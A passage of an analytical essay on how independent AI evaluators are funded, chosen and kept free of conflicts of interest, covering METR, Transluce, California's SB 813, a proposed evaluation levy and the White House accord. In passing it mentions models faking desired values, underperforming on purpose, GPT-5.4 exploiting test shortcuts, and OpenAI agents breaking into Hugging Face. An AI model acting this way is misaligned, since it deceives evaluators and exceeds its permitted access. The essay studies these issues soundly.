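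Bak-Coleman applies METR's test to the whole field. In the first part of his critique, published on 28 November, he says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He also says that much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism.

His examples are mostly about careers. Page Hedley runs Guidelight, which sets AI standards. He previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds METR lists among its supporters. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. He also signed the forum's letter, as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Neither career is improper, but a reader who treats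 METR and Transluce as two unconnected checks on a developer would overestimate how separate they are.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". He expects the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds about the industry. He answers that he is worried about the structure and whether the public can be expected to trust it, not about individual intentions.

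The comparison is more convincing about appearances than about bias, since METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, and a donor who owns shares in one of them is a step further away than the company itself. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured" in the second part of his critique, but he identifies no finding that a donor or a former employer changed. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the warning threshold is also some evidence against his claim. Still, evaluators whose only power is persuasion should worry about appearances almost as much as about bias.

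### The gaps in the checklist

The second part, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), came out on 3 December and deals with the wording of AEF-1. Bak-Coleman begins with a parable about two siblings who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. He worries that he would lose the job and any future invitation to evaluate if he wrote a harsh report, so he writes a kind one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

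Past jobs are the clearest omission. The checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor, so someone who resigned last month can answer no. Bak-Coleman gives two cases. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor in the company's published safety document for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he is now on the technical staff, and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job.

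Scientific journals dealt with this long ago. *PNAS*, a general science journal, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. The same window would cover Hewitt's work on GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, and Cunningham's move. Neither man hid his past, since Bak-Coleman found both connections on their own websites, but readers shouldn't have to search for each contributor's CV.

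A look-back period would not catch a job that somebody hopes to get, as the most striking example shows. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No", correctly, because the person did not yet work there. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures in the assessment, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. METR deserves credit for that, but the checklist question was too narrow. Disclosure also has limits, because a reader who learns about the talks can't tell what difference they made, particularly with so much of the evidence redacted. Taking the person off the assessment would have been a better remedy, if METR could spare them.

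AEF-1 also forbids control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly forbid control by its rivals, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's equity stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI brought in as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. Goodfire also raises money from investors rather than donors, and any bias from the stake would more likely make it harsh on OpenAI than lenient.

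The drafting problem is easy to fix, since the checklist's employment question already mentions "direct competitors" and the rule on control could mention them too. In their September letter, the forum's signatories had gone further than AEF-1, asking that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator. That would rule out control by a competitor but still allow a minority stake like the one Anthropic bought.

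The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. They count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could adopt this rule almost unchanged. A former OpenAI engineer could explain to the team how the company's logs work, and leave the conclusions about OpenAI to others.

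Family ties are harder to define. Transluce recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, whether held directly or through a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant. That rule doesn't cover the sister and father in the parable, or close friends. It might not cover a spouse's unpaid position either, though critics of the Hugging Face investigation objected to a spouse's board seat. A rule could name siblings and parents and cover jobs and board seats as well as shares. A rule for friendship would be difficult to write, so METR's open-ended test probably works better there than any list.

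Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy has a similar gap. It defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for a developer when they gave the money, so the published percentage would exclude a donor who left Anthropic a week before donating and kept a large shareholding. It would also exclude a wealthy investor who had never worked there. An evaluator could close most of this gap by asking its larger donors what they own and publishing the answers, though some donors might then give their money elsewhere.

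### What a tighter rule would leave unsolved

The usual defence of using former lab staff as evaluators is that the field is small and they know the models best. This is reasonable, since a ban on everyone who has worked in the industry would leave few qualified people. Developers value the same knowledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise among the things evaluators need, including an understanding of how evaluations can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent and to own no equity in the company they assess.

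This defence supports letting former employees take part, but it doesn't justify leaving their former jobs off a form, because disclosure excludes nobody. Most of the changes Bak-Coleman's examples suggest would take very little effort: a look-back period of a few years, a question about job talks, a mention of competitors in the rule on control, and a declaration of donors' holdings. The expertise argument is stronger against compulsory recusal, because an evaluator with five people who understand a system can't easily lose two of them. Even so, the cardiologists' compromise would let those two share what they know without making the final judgment.

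However carefully a disclosure rule is worded, it will not change the job market. METR can match the labs' base salaries, but a non-profit has no shares to offer, and much of the pay at a company about to go public comes as shares. Evaluators will keep getting offers from the companies they assess, and a rule can only make them report the offers or step aside. They will also want developers to invite them back, which gives developers some influence that no disclosure form would record.

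Shared donors and careers pose a similar problem. The forum's signatories recommend that each company take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This guards well against one person's bias or one team's blind spot, but it helps less if the same foundations fund all the teams and the same people have worked in several of them. To change that, evaluators would need money from new funders and staff trained outside AI companies. Philanthropy may not supply enough of that money. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for funding independent assessments describes charitable support as "unpredictable and insufficient" for a field that has to grow.

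## The case for licensed evaluators paid from compulsory fees

AI companies could easily afford to pay for evaluation, but a company that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. One proposal would therefore require companies by law to pay into a pooled fund that no company controls, and let somebody else choose the evaluators. The evaluators would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with a government licence to check AI systems against set criteria. American states have begun to set up the licences, but the fund is still a proposal.

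### How an independent verification organization works

Much of the idea comes from Fathom, an American group that promotes it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for California's senators, names Fathom as the source of the state's bill. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state licenses several expert bodies, then decides, with advice from the public, what they should verify, such as a level of risk. Each body sets technical criteria for that goal and checks the models of companies that apply. A company whose model passes gets a certificate, and the state may also give it some protection against lawsuits. The certificate is withdrawn if the model falls below the standard, and a body loses its licence if it is no longer independent of industry.

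Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a seal on a whole model would cover too much. They want each finding to apply to one version of a system in a stated use, and to list whatever the evaluator left out. The same model might screen job applicants at one firm and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the first use would need an independent verification organization. Such a finding comes much closer to assessing the model's judgment in real use than a certificate for the whole model would.

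Such a finding has no fixed expiry date. The evaluator has to reassess the system when the developer releases a new version or changes the software around it, and should keep watching for incidents between assessments. Leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, so reassessments could be frequent.

In California, the Government Operations Agency will grant the licence, which the law calls a designation. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists the grounds the agency is to consider before suspending or ending a designation: failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the evaluator's integrity, objectivity or competence. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), had the state's attorney general designate evaluators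 for renewable three-year periods. The final act sets no term for a designation and no expiry date for a finding.

### Expertise and competition

Fathom argues that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that the rules they write soon become outdated. Under its model, elected governments decide which outcomes matter, and specialists decide how to measure them and update the tests. This partly answers the complaint that private evaluators choose for themselves which harms deserve attention. The model also spreads the work across several private bodies, so a minister who wanted a lenient result would have to influence them instead of the head of one agency.

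Fathom expects customers to prefer verified products, which would make safety a commercial advantage. It also expects states to recognise each other's verifications, much as they recognise each other's driving licences, so that a national standard could emerge without an act of Congress. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Fathom survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. However, Fathom has an interest in that result, and few respondents can have known much about the idea.

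These evaluators, however, compete for the business of the companies they evaluate. In Fathom's version each IVO also writes its own criteria, so a company could look for easy criteria as well as a lenient evaluator. Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Those agencies were officially designated too, but they still gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. A finance ministry can't shop around in this way, because the law determines which fiscal watchdog examines its forecasts.

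### What the laws require so far

Johnson reports that policymakers worried about serious AI risks are increasingly turning to evaluators. Some have created a licence, while others have ordered audits. Kalkar and colleagues compare the American laws and bills as of October 2026, and record no rule on who picks or pays the evaluator in Connecticut, Illinois or the federal bill.

| Measure | Status | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who picks and pays the evaluator? |
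|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; agency's rules due by 1 January 2028 | No | The company may do both, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Became law 9 September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 | No, but auditors must register to do covered audits | The state assigns nobody; auditors pay an annual registration fee |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No; a pilot | The state approves up to five IVOs; no rule recorded on choosing among them or on payment |
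| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, yearly, for large frontier developers | No rule recorded, but auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No; only a study of whether IVOs would be useful | Does not arise |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026; still a bill in October | It would be, every six months, for very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department would license IVOs; no rule recorded on choice or payment |

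California therefore has a licence but no compulsory audits, while Illinois requires audits but has no licence. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, although Connecticut had passed its pilot four months earlier. In Illinois, much will depend on how "financially independent" is interpreted. A strict reading would stop a company from paying its own auditor. A looser one, closer to accounting practice, would allow a normal fee but bar the auditor from owning the company's shares.

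SB 813 was much stronger before it became law. The early version would have let a court presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate when the harm occurred, unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer and an even stronger one to find a lenient evaluator. Under the final act, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change is sensible while companies can choose their evaluators, but it leaves them little reason to apply.

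AB 1405 deals with some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. That would rule out the job talks that METR disclosed in November, if the act applied. But the ban applies only to "covered" audits, which SB 813 defines as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a review that a developer invites for other reasons may fall outside it. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, or auditing one that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced those periods with a general ban on interests and relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence. The general wording may cover more kinds of ties,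 but it also lets an auditor who left a developer within the past year argue that the old job does not impair their independence.

The two compulsory schemes, in Illinois and in the federal bill, cover catastrophic risks from frontier models, so neither would help a hospital or an employer find out whether a system gives sound advice. Kalkar and colleagues object that focusing on catastrophic risks lets developers set the agenda. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Biased hiring decisions would never reach that threshold, no matter how many people lost jobs.

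Washenko (2026) reported on 7 December that California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### What the choice of evaluator can change

Letting companies choose their own evaluators could make faults less likely to be found. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly marks down applicants who took time off to care for a relative, and three licensed evaluators could examine it. The first would catch the fault 90% of the time, the second 70% and the third 40%. A company that wants a clean report and knows the evaluators' reputations would pick the third, so the chance of finding the fault would be 40%. If a committee assigned an evaluator at random,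 the chance would be about 67%, the average of the three.

A second test by a different evaluator, also chosen at random, would help further. If the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the two catches the fault is 97%, 94% or 82%, depending on the pair, and averages 91%. But evaluators who trained together and use the same methods may overlook the same things, and random assignment can't correct for that. In the extreme case, a fault that gets past a better evaluator always gets past a worse one, so the second test helps only if the second evaluator is the better of the two, and the average falls to 83%.

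Stricter licensing would also help. If the agency withdrew the third evaluator's licence, even a company free to choose its evaluator would face a 70% chance of detection, slightly better than under random assignment among all three. Supporters of a competitive market can fairly say that good licensing would achieve much of the improvement. But the agency would first have to identify the weak evaluator, which it can't do from clean reports. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping test cases with known faults into evaluators' routine work, as forensic laboratories do with their examiners.

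The example assumes that companies want lenient evaluators, which won't always be true. A firm that fears a lawsuit may prefer to hear about a fault before its customers do. But if even some companies prefer leniency, strict evaluators lose their business and have a reason to soften. According to Tech Policy Press, research on financial auditing finds that auditors' financial ties tilt findings towards what managers want.

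### A levy, an administrator and a reserve

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice away from companies altogether. Under their design, the law would require frontier companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee would rise with the expected work, which depends on how many model families a company has, how much they have changed and how complicated they are to assess. Businesses that only use AI would start to contribute as evaluation spread to them. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the fund's budget, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year.

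They don't set a rate, but Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, suggested 0.05% of what a company invests in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies in 2025. A single $10 million contribution would match the annual budget of the American government's testing center. Their fund would also choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. But joining would be voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to join.

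In Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory version, an oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and pay for the work. A committee with fixed-term members would oversee the assignments. If an education company built an AI tutor on a frontier model, for example, IVOs with experience of both AI and schools would submit plans for what they would test and what information they needed. The committee would reject technically inadequate plans, compare the costs of the rest, and choose by competition or rotation. The company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a different one.

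The evaluator could collect its fee in stages, as it finished gathering data, handed over its evidence and delivered the report. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, which would make it hard to reward an evaluator for a lenient report. IVOs also couldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they found, because an evaluator hoping for a consulting contract has a reason to be lenient.

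Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests, investigations of incidents and second opinions on disputed findings. Documented signs of risk would trigger the spending, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto it. Without the reserve, a company that disliked a finding, or a school that doubted a clean one, could only ask the same evaluator to look again. Other accounts would pay for public reporting, administration, and grants for training and new methods.

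### The models for the fund

Fiscal watchdogs get their money from taxpayers, so they offer no parallel for a levy on the bodies under review. Kalkar and colleagues rely mainly on the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress provided for the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies and securities brokers must pay it an "accounting support fee", and those that refuse face legal action. No company can cut off the board's funding by withholding its own fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, oversees the board and its budget.

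This is a good precedent only for collecting the money. The fee pays for the supervision of auditors, but each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. If an IVO fund copied only the board's financing, independent supervisors would oversee evaluators that the companies had chosen.

Better precedents for assignment exist elsewhere. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a bank or insurer by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. When the regulator appoints, the arrangement is very close to what an IVO fund would do, except that it is case by case and without a pool. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992 and can't choose another reviewer, but the government does those reviews itself.

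The remaining models have no compulsory fees. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. The trust holds the members' contracts and protects them from dismissal by Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord pay for factory safety checks on a sliding scale, but signing is voluntary. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US government and vehicle makers and keeps its scientific committees separate from these sponsors. None of these bodies combines a compulsory pool with private evaluators whom somebody else assigns, so the whole design is untested, although most of its parts are familiar.

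### Capture of the licensing body

A licensing scheme creates a new target for capture, because anyone who captured the licensing body could influence every evaluator at once, rather than only METR or Transluce. Developers will have opportunities to influence that body. SB 813 requires working groups to advise on standards and criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will help decide who is fit to examine their employers.

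Governments will also have opportunities to influence evaluators. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department, which has already redirected its own testing center, would issue the licences. One of California's grounds for ending a designation is conduct that calls an evaluator's objectivity into question, which is broad enough to use against an evaluator whose report embarrassed somebody powerful. Evaluators who know this may become cautious even if no licensing body threatens them or orders them to change a finding.

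Kalkar and colleagues reply by dividing the powers. Legislators would decide which systems need evaluation, standards bodies would set the methods, and the oversight body would license evaluators but run no tests itself. A separate arbitrator would settle disputes over access to information. The oversight body wouldn't have to be part of the government. For example, ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, is a non-profit that uses published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals.

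This would make capture harder, but less than the number of bodies suggests. The fund administrator would sit inside the oversight body, so whoever controlled that body might soon control the administrator too. Most of the institutions don't exist yet, and they would probably recruit from the small circle of people who already move between labs and evaluators. Published reasons and a right of appeal would probably protect an evaluator facing the loss of its licence better than another committee would. SB 813 leaves both to the agency's future procedures. Outsiders could also regularly review the licensing body, as the OECD recommends for fiscal watchdogs.

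### Checklists and missing expertise

Evaluators who must satisfy a licensing body may learn to do only what it asks. Kalkar and colleagues themselves warn that a lucrative industry could reduce evaluation to "streamlined checklists", and their payment rule might encourage this because an evaluator would earn its fee by following its approved plan. If the people testing the AI tutor for wrong answers noticed that it praised weak work, they would have to justify investigating that and perhaps ask for a larger budget.

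As safeguards, evaluators could report unplanned findings separately, and the reserve could pay to follow them up. The oversight body would re-examine a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random, and make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense. These checks would probably catch careless work more often than unimaginative work, because a dull but carefully completed checklist would pass.

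Evaluators have few proven methods for measuring real-world judgment, which makes the problem harder. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an evaluator report that no reliable method exists, or that a company supplied too little evidence for a conclusion, and adding requirements as the science improves. This is more honest than forcing a pass or fail, but a compulsory scheme would begin with whatever is easiest to test and would need deliberate spending to develop tests for what is harder to measure. Two of the paper's four authors run a project on testing AI in everyday use, so they have a stake in where that money goes, though the shortage of methods they describe is real.

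Compulsory audits could also begin before enough people are qualified to do them. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no institution yet accredits or certifies AI evaluators. Illinois's audits will nevertheless start in 2028, and California's agency must write its rules by that year. Waiting for the profession to mature first is also a problem, because people rarely train for work that nobody has to buy. A levy that began a year or two before the audits could pay for the training.

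## The case for voluntary evaluation, and the case against evaluation

Statutes, disclosure rules and compulsory fees are meant to stop developers from controlling their evaluators. Some people think these measures are a mistake, for different reasons. The White House and parts of the AI industry want companies to choose their own evaluators, under standards they agree among themselves. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think outside evaluation mostly protects companies from criticism. They argue that evaluators can't stop a release, but that their presence suggests someone is in charge.

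### The White House framework

President Trump signed the executive order that set up the voluntary testing framework on 2 June 2026. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, calls the order a departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to hold AI back. Developers can give federal agencies early access to models with advanced hacking abilities for a 30-day review. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

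Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the testing standards are classified and that only participating companies get the details. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether a participating company had to pass anything difficult.

A White House official explained the approach to Curi in September by saying that companies have the most expertise and understand what the framework requires. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies that think the situation is dire are free to slow their own models. The same official complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything", even though the policy relies on them to agree on standards.

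### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Each company promised "robust internal controls" on its models, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider what the internal and external auditors report.

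Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. According to its text, codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

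The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

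In this company-pays model, the evaluated company chooses and pays its own evaluator. It also writes the internal standards, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. An auditor can check whether the company meets its own standard, but that check doesn't show whether the standard is high enough. A finance ministry in the same position would define a prudent forecast, hire a consultant to confirm that its forecast met that definition, and send the report to its own ministers.

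### Why companies might choose well

The companies' best argument is that they know how to test their own models. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. An evaluator with a limited setup could therefore honestly report that a dangerous model was weak.

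OpenAI now has a playbook that advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. OpenAI also wants reports to state what claim the test supports, what setup was used, and how the evaluator checked for distortions such as leaked answers or a model that underperforms on purpose. The advice is sensible, and most of it would improve a public evaluator's work too. But the playbook has no rules on who chooses the evaluator or on conflicts of interest. It covers what models can do and how well safeguards hold, so it would be little help to someone testing whether a model gives sound advice to a tenant or a patient.

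One of the playbook's examples shows the value of outside checks. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A company selling the model might have checked less carefully for errors that made it look more capable.

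Sometimes only the developer can run a test. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI invited outside reviewers to criticise its methods instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Voluntary evaluation worked fairly well here, although OpenAI had picked the reviewers.

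Supporters also worry about writing rules too early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, surveyed its members' practice in 2025. Its report, *Third-Party Assessments*, describes outside assessors checking the developer's own tests, testing the model with their own methods, and providing skills or staff that the developer lacks. Members would use them "where appropriate" to complement internal work, with more scrutiny as a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. The forum admits that there are no technical standards for such tests, which makes results hard to compare. A law that set the methods now might well lock in bad ones. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress.

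A voluntary scheme can also start sooner. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

The argument about protecting secrets is harder to assess. Companies will share more with evaluators they trust with confidential information, and a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its standard contract treats results from unreleased models as confidential. Checking for secrets is reasonable, but a right to approve a report for accuracy gives the company a say over the findings. The company could get most of the benefit of an accuracy review by sending corrections and letting the evaluator decide whether to accept them.

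Incident disclosure also depends on goodwill. In September, after identifying six new incidents of its own, OpenAI proposed a voluntary playbook for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that the proposal was good but insufficient because it relies only on companies' goodwill.

### Letting laboratories review each other

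Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Rival engineers would understand the systems and have no wish to flatter a competitor. Curi reports that some people think this unlikely because competition is so fierce. A company that worries about showing its secrets to a non-profit will also worry far more about showing them to a rival.

Incentives can also distort reviews by rival labs. A lab that reviews a rival once has a reason to be harsh. If two labs review each other every few months, both may write mild reports to avoid damaging ones in return. Readers couldn't easily tell whether a mild report meant that the model had few problems or that the reviewer had held back. Under the cardiologists' rule, rival engineers could still explain a system to an independent team.

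### The argument that evaluation gives cover

The campaigners who reject outside evaluation fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Finding a dangerous ability protects people only if someone then has to delay, change or withdraw the model.
2. Nobody has to. Regulation doesn't make a bad result binding, and no outside evaluation is known to have blocked a release.
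3. Evaluation puts the burden of proof on the public. When experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to prove it safe, but evaluators let them continue until somebody proves a particular model dangerous.
4. Evaluators need the companies' goodwill to get access, and they share staff and friends with them, so they hold back.
5. Politicians and the public see evaluators at work and conclude that the situation is under control. Meanwhile, evaluation attracts money and talent that could go into campaigning for binding rules.

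The campaigners conclude that evaluation currently does more harm than good, and that the donors who fund it should fund campaigns instead. Their argument applies even to honest evaluators, because an accurate report that today's model can't help build a weapon may still make a minister less worried about the next model.

Defenders of evaluation reply that regulation has begun to appear. Illinois will require yearly audits, and the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI includes outside evaluation. This only partly answers the campaigners, because a law can require a developer to be audited without requiring it to act on the result. Defenders add that legislators can't easily require tests that nobody has invented, so evaluators make a binding law more practical by inventing them. That is plausible, but it could also become an excuse for indefinite delay unless someone is pushing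 for the law.

A finding also seems able to help when no one has to act on it. Fiscal watchdogs have influence even though they can't block a budget. Outside reviewers changed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but there is much less evidence that they change whether a company releases a model. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but Rugaber and colleagues don't attribute that decision to an outside evaluator.

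The complaint about the burden of proof is really about the law. Products are generally legal until legislators restrict them, so campaigners need evidence to persuade legislators whether or not evaluators exist. American drug companies did not have to prove that their products work until 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. If AI companies had to prove their models safe, someone independent would still have to check the proof.

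Defenders say critics should judge evaluators by what they do, not by their ties to companies. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold is good evidence for this defence. OpenAI's approval clause supports the critics, because readers can't take reassurance from an evaluator's silence if the company had to approve what the evaluator published.

The argument depends most on the claim about false reassurance, for which there is little direct evidence either way. The accord fits the claim well, since Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and the companies could announce auditors long before any audit was finished. But METR's account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face can hardly have reassured anyone. The campaigners therefore have a better case against evaluators who can't publish freely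 than against evaluation in general. Those evaluators could demand better terms or refuse the work without other evaluators having to stop.

### Window dressing in fiscal policy

Fiscal councils face a milder version of this charge. In a footnote to *Independent Fiscal Institutions in Comparative Constitutional Perspective*, Viney and Poole (2018) allow that the councils may turn out to be "window dressing". After the 2008 crisis, governments facing a bewildered public may have wanted to look competent with money. Viney and Poole only raise the possibility, because their study of the British and Australian watchdogs covers their origins and functions, not their effectiveness. They themselves take a more favourable view of a council, as a way for a government to bind itself in the interests of future generations.

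A government and an AI company can both invite scrutiny to win back trust without giving up control. But a fiscal council created only for show might have no effect, whereas the campaigners accuse AI evaluators of doing harm by making binding rules less likely. The equivalent charge against a fiscal council would be that its existence makes voters tolerate larger deficits.

A bad initial motive also needn't determine what a watchdog becomes. Viney and Poole expect councils to add functions whatever their origin, and they expect competition between political parties to help. For example, an opposition party that wants its election promises costed has a reason to support a larger role for the council. An AI evaluator hired by a company is less likely to expand this way, because the company can replace it if it becomes troublesome.

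If fiscal councils were only for show, official forecasts would stay as optimistic after a council opened as they were before, and governments would not revise their figures when the council criticised them. Forecasts are more accurate in European Union countries with councils, which suggests that councils do have an effect. This evidence is not decisive, because a government that already forecasts honestly has little reason to avoid setting one up. A fairer test would compare the change in each country's forecasts after its council opened with the change over the same period in countries that never created one.

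### What would tell the views apart

The two views of AI evaluation also lead to different expectations, and people could check several of them during 2027.

| What to watch | If voluntary evaluation works | If evaluation mainly gives cover |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the accord | They finish and publish, and some findings are unfavourable | Companies announce them, but reports stay private or never arrive |
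| Releases after a bad finding | Companies delay or change the model | Releases go ahead as planned |
| Internal standards | The six companies' standards become similar and stricter | They stay far apart, or loosen when a model would fail |
| Lobbying | Companies support putting the commitments into law | Companies cite their auditors as a reason not to legislate |

The row on releases matters most and will be the hardest to check. Unless evaluators publish their findings with dates, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ignored a warning or never received one.

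Researchers could test the claim about false reassurance now, with a survey. They would tell one randomly chosen group that outside experts evaluate AI models, tell a second group the same but add that the experts can't stop a release, and tell a third group nothing. All three would say how strongly they support binding rules. If only the first group showed less support than the third, people would be misunderstanding what evaluators can do, and evaluators could correct that by stating the limits of their power on the first page of every report. If the second group also showed less support, the campaigners would have a much stronger case.

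## Whether the source of money changes the findings

Any way of paying AI evaluators, whether through taxes, donations, a levy or direct payment by the companies, raises the worry that the payer will influence the results. Fiscal watchdogs get nearly all their money from public funds, so their experience shows how a country can stop a government from using money against its own critic, but not what happens when a private company pays the person who checks it. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India.

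### How governments pay their watchdogs

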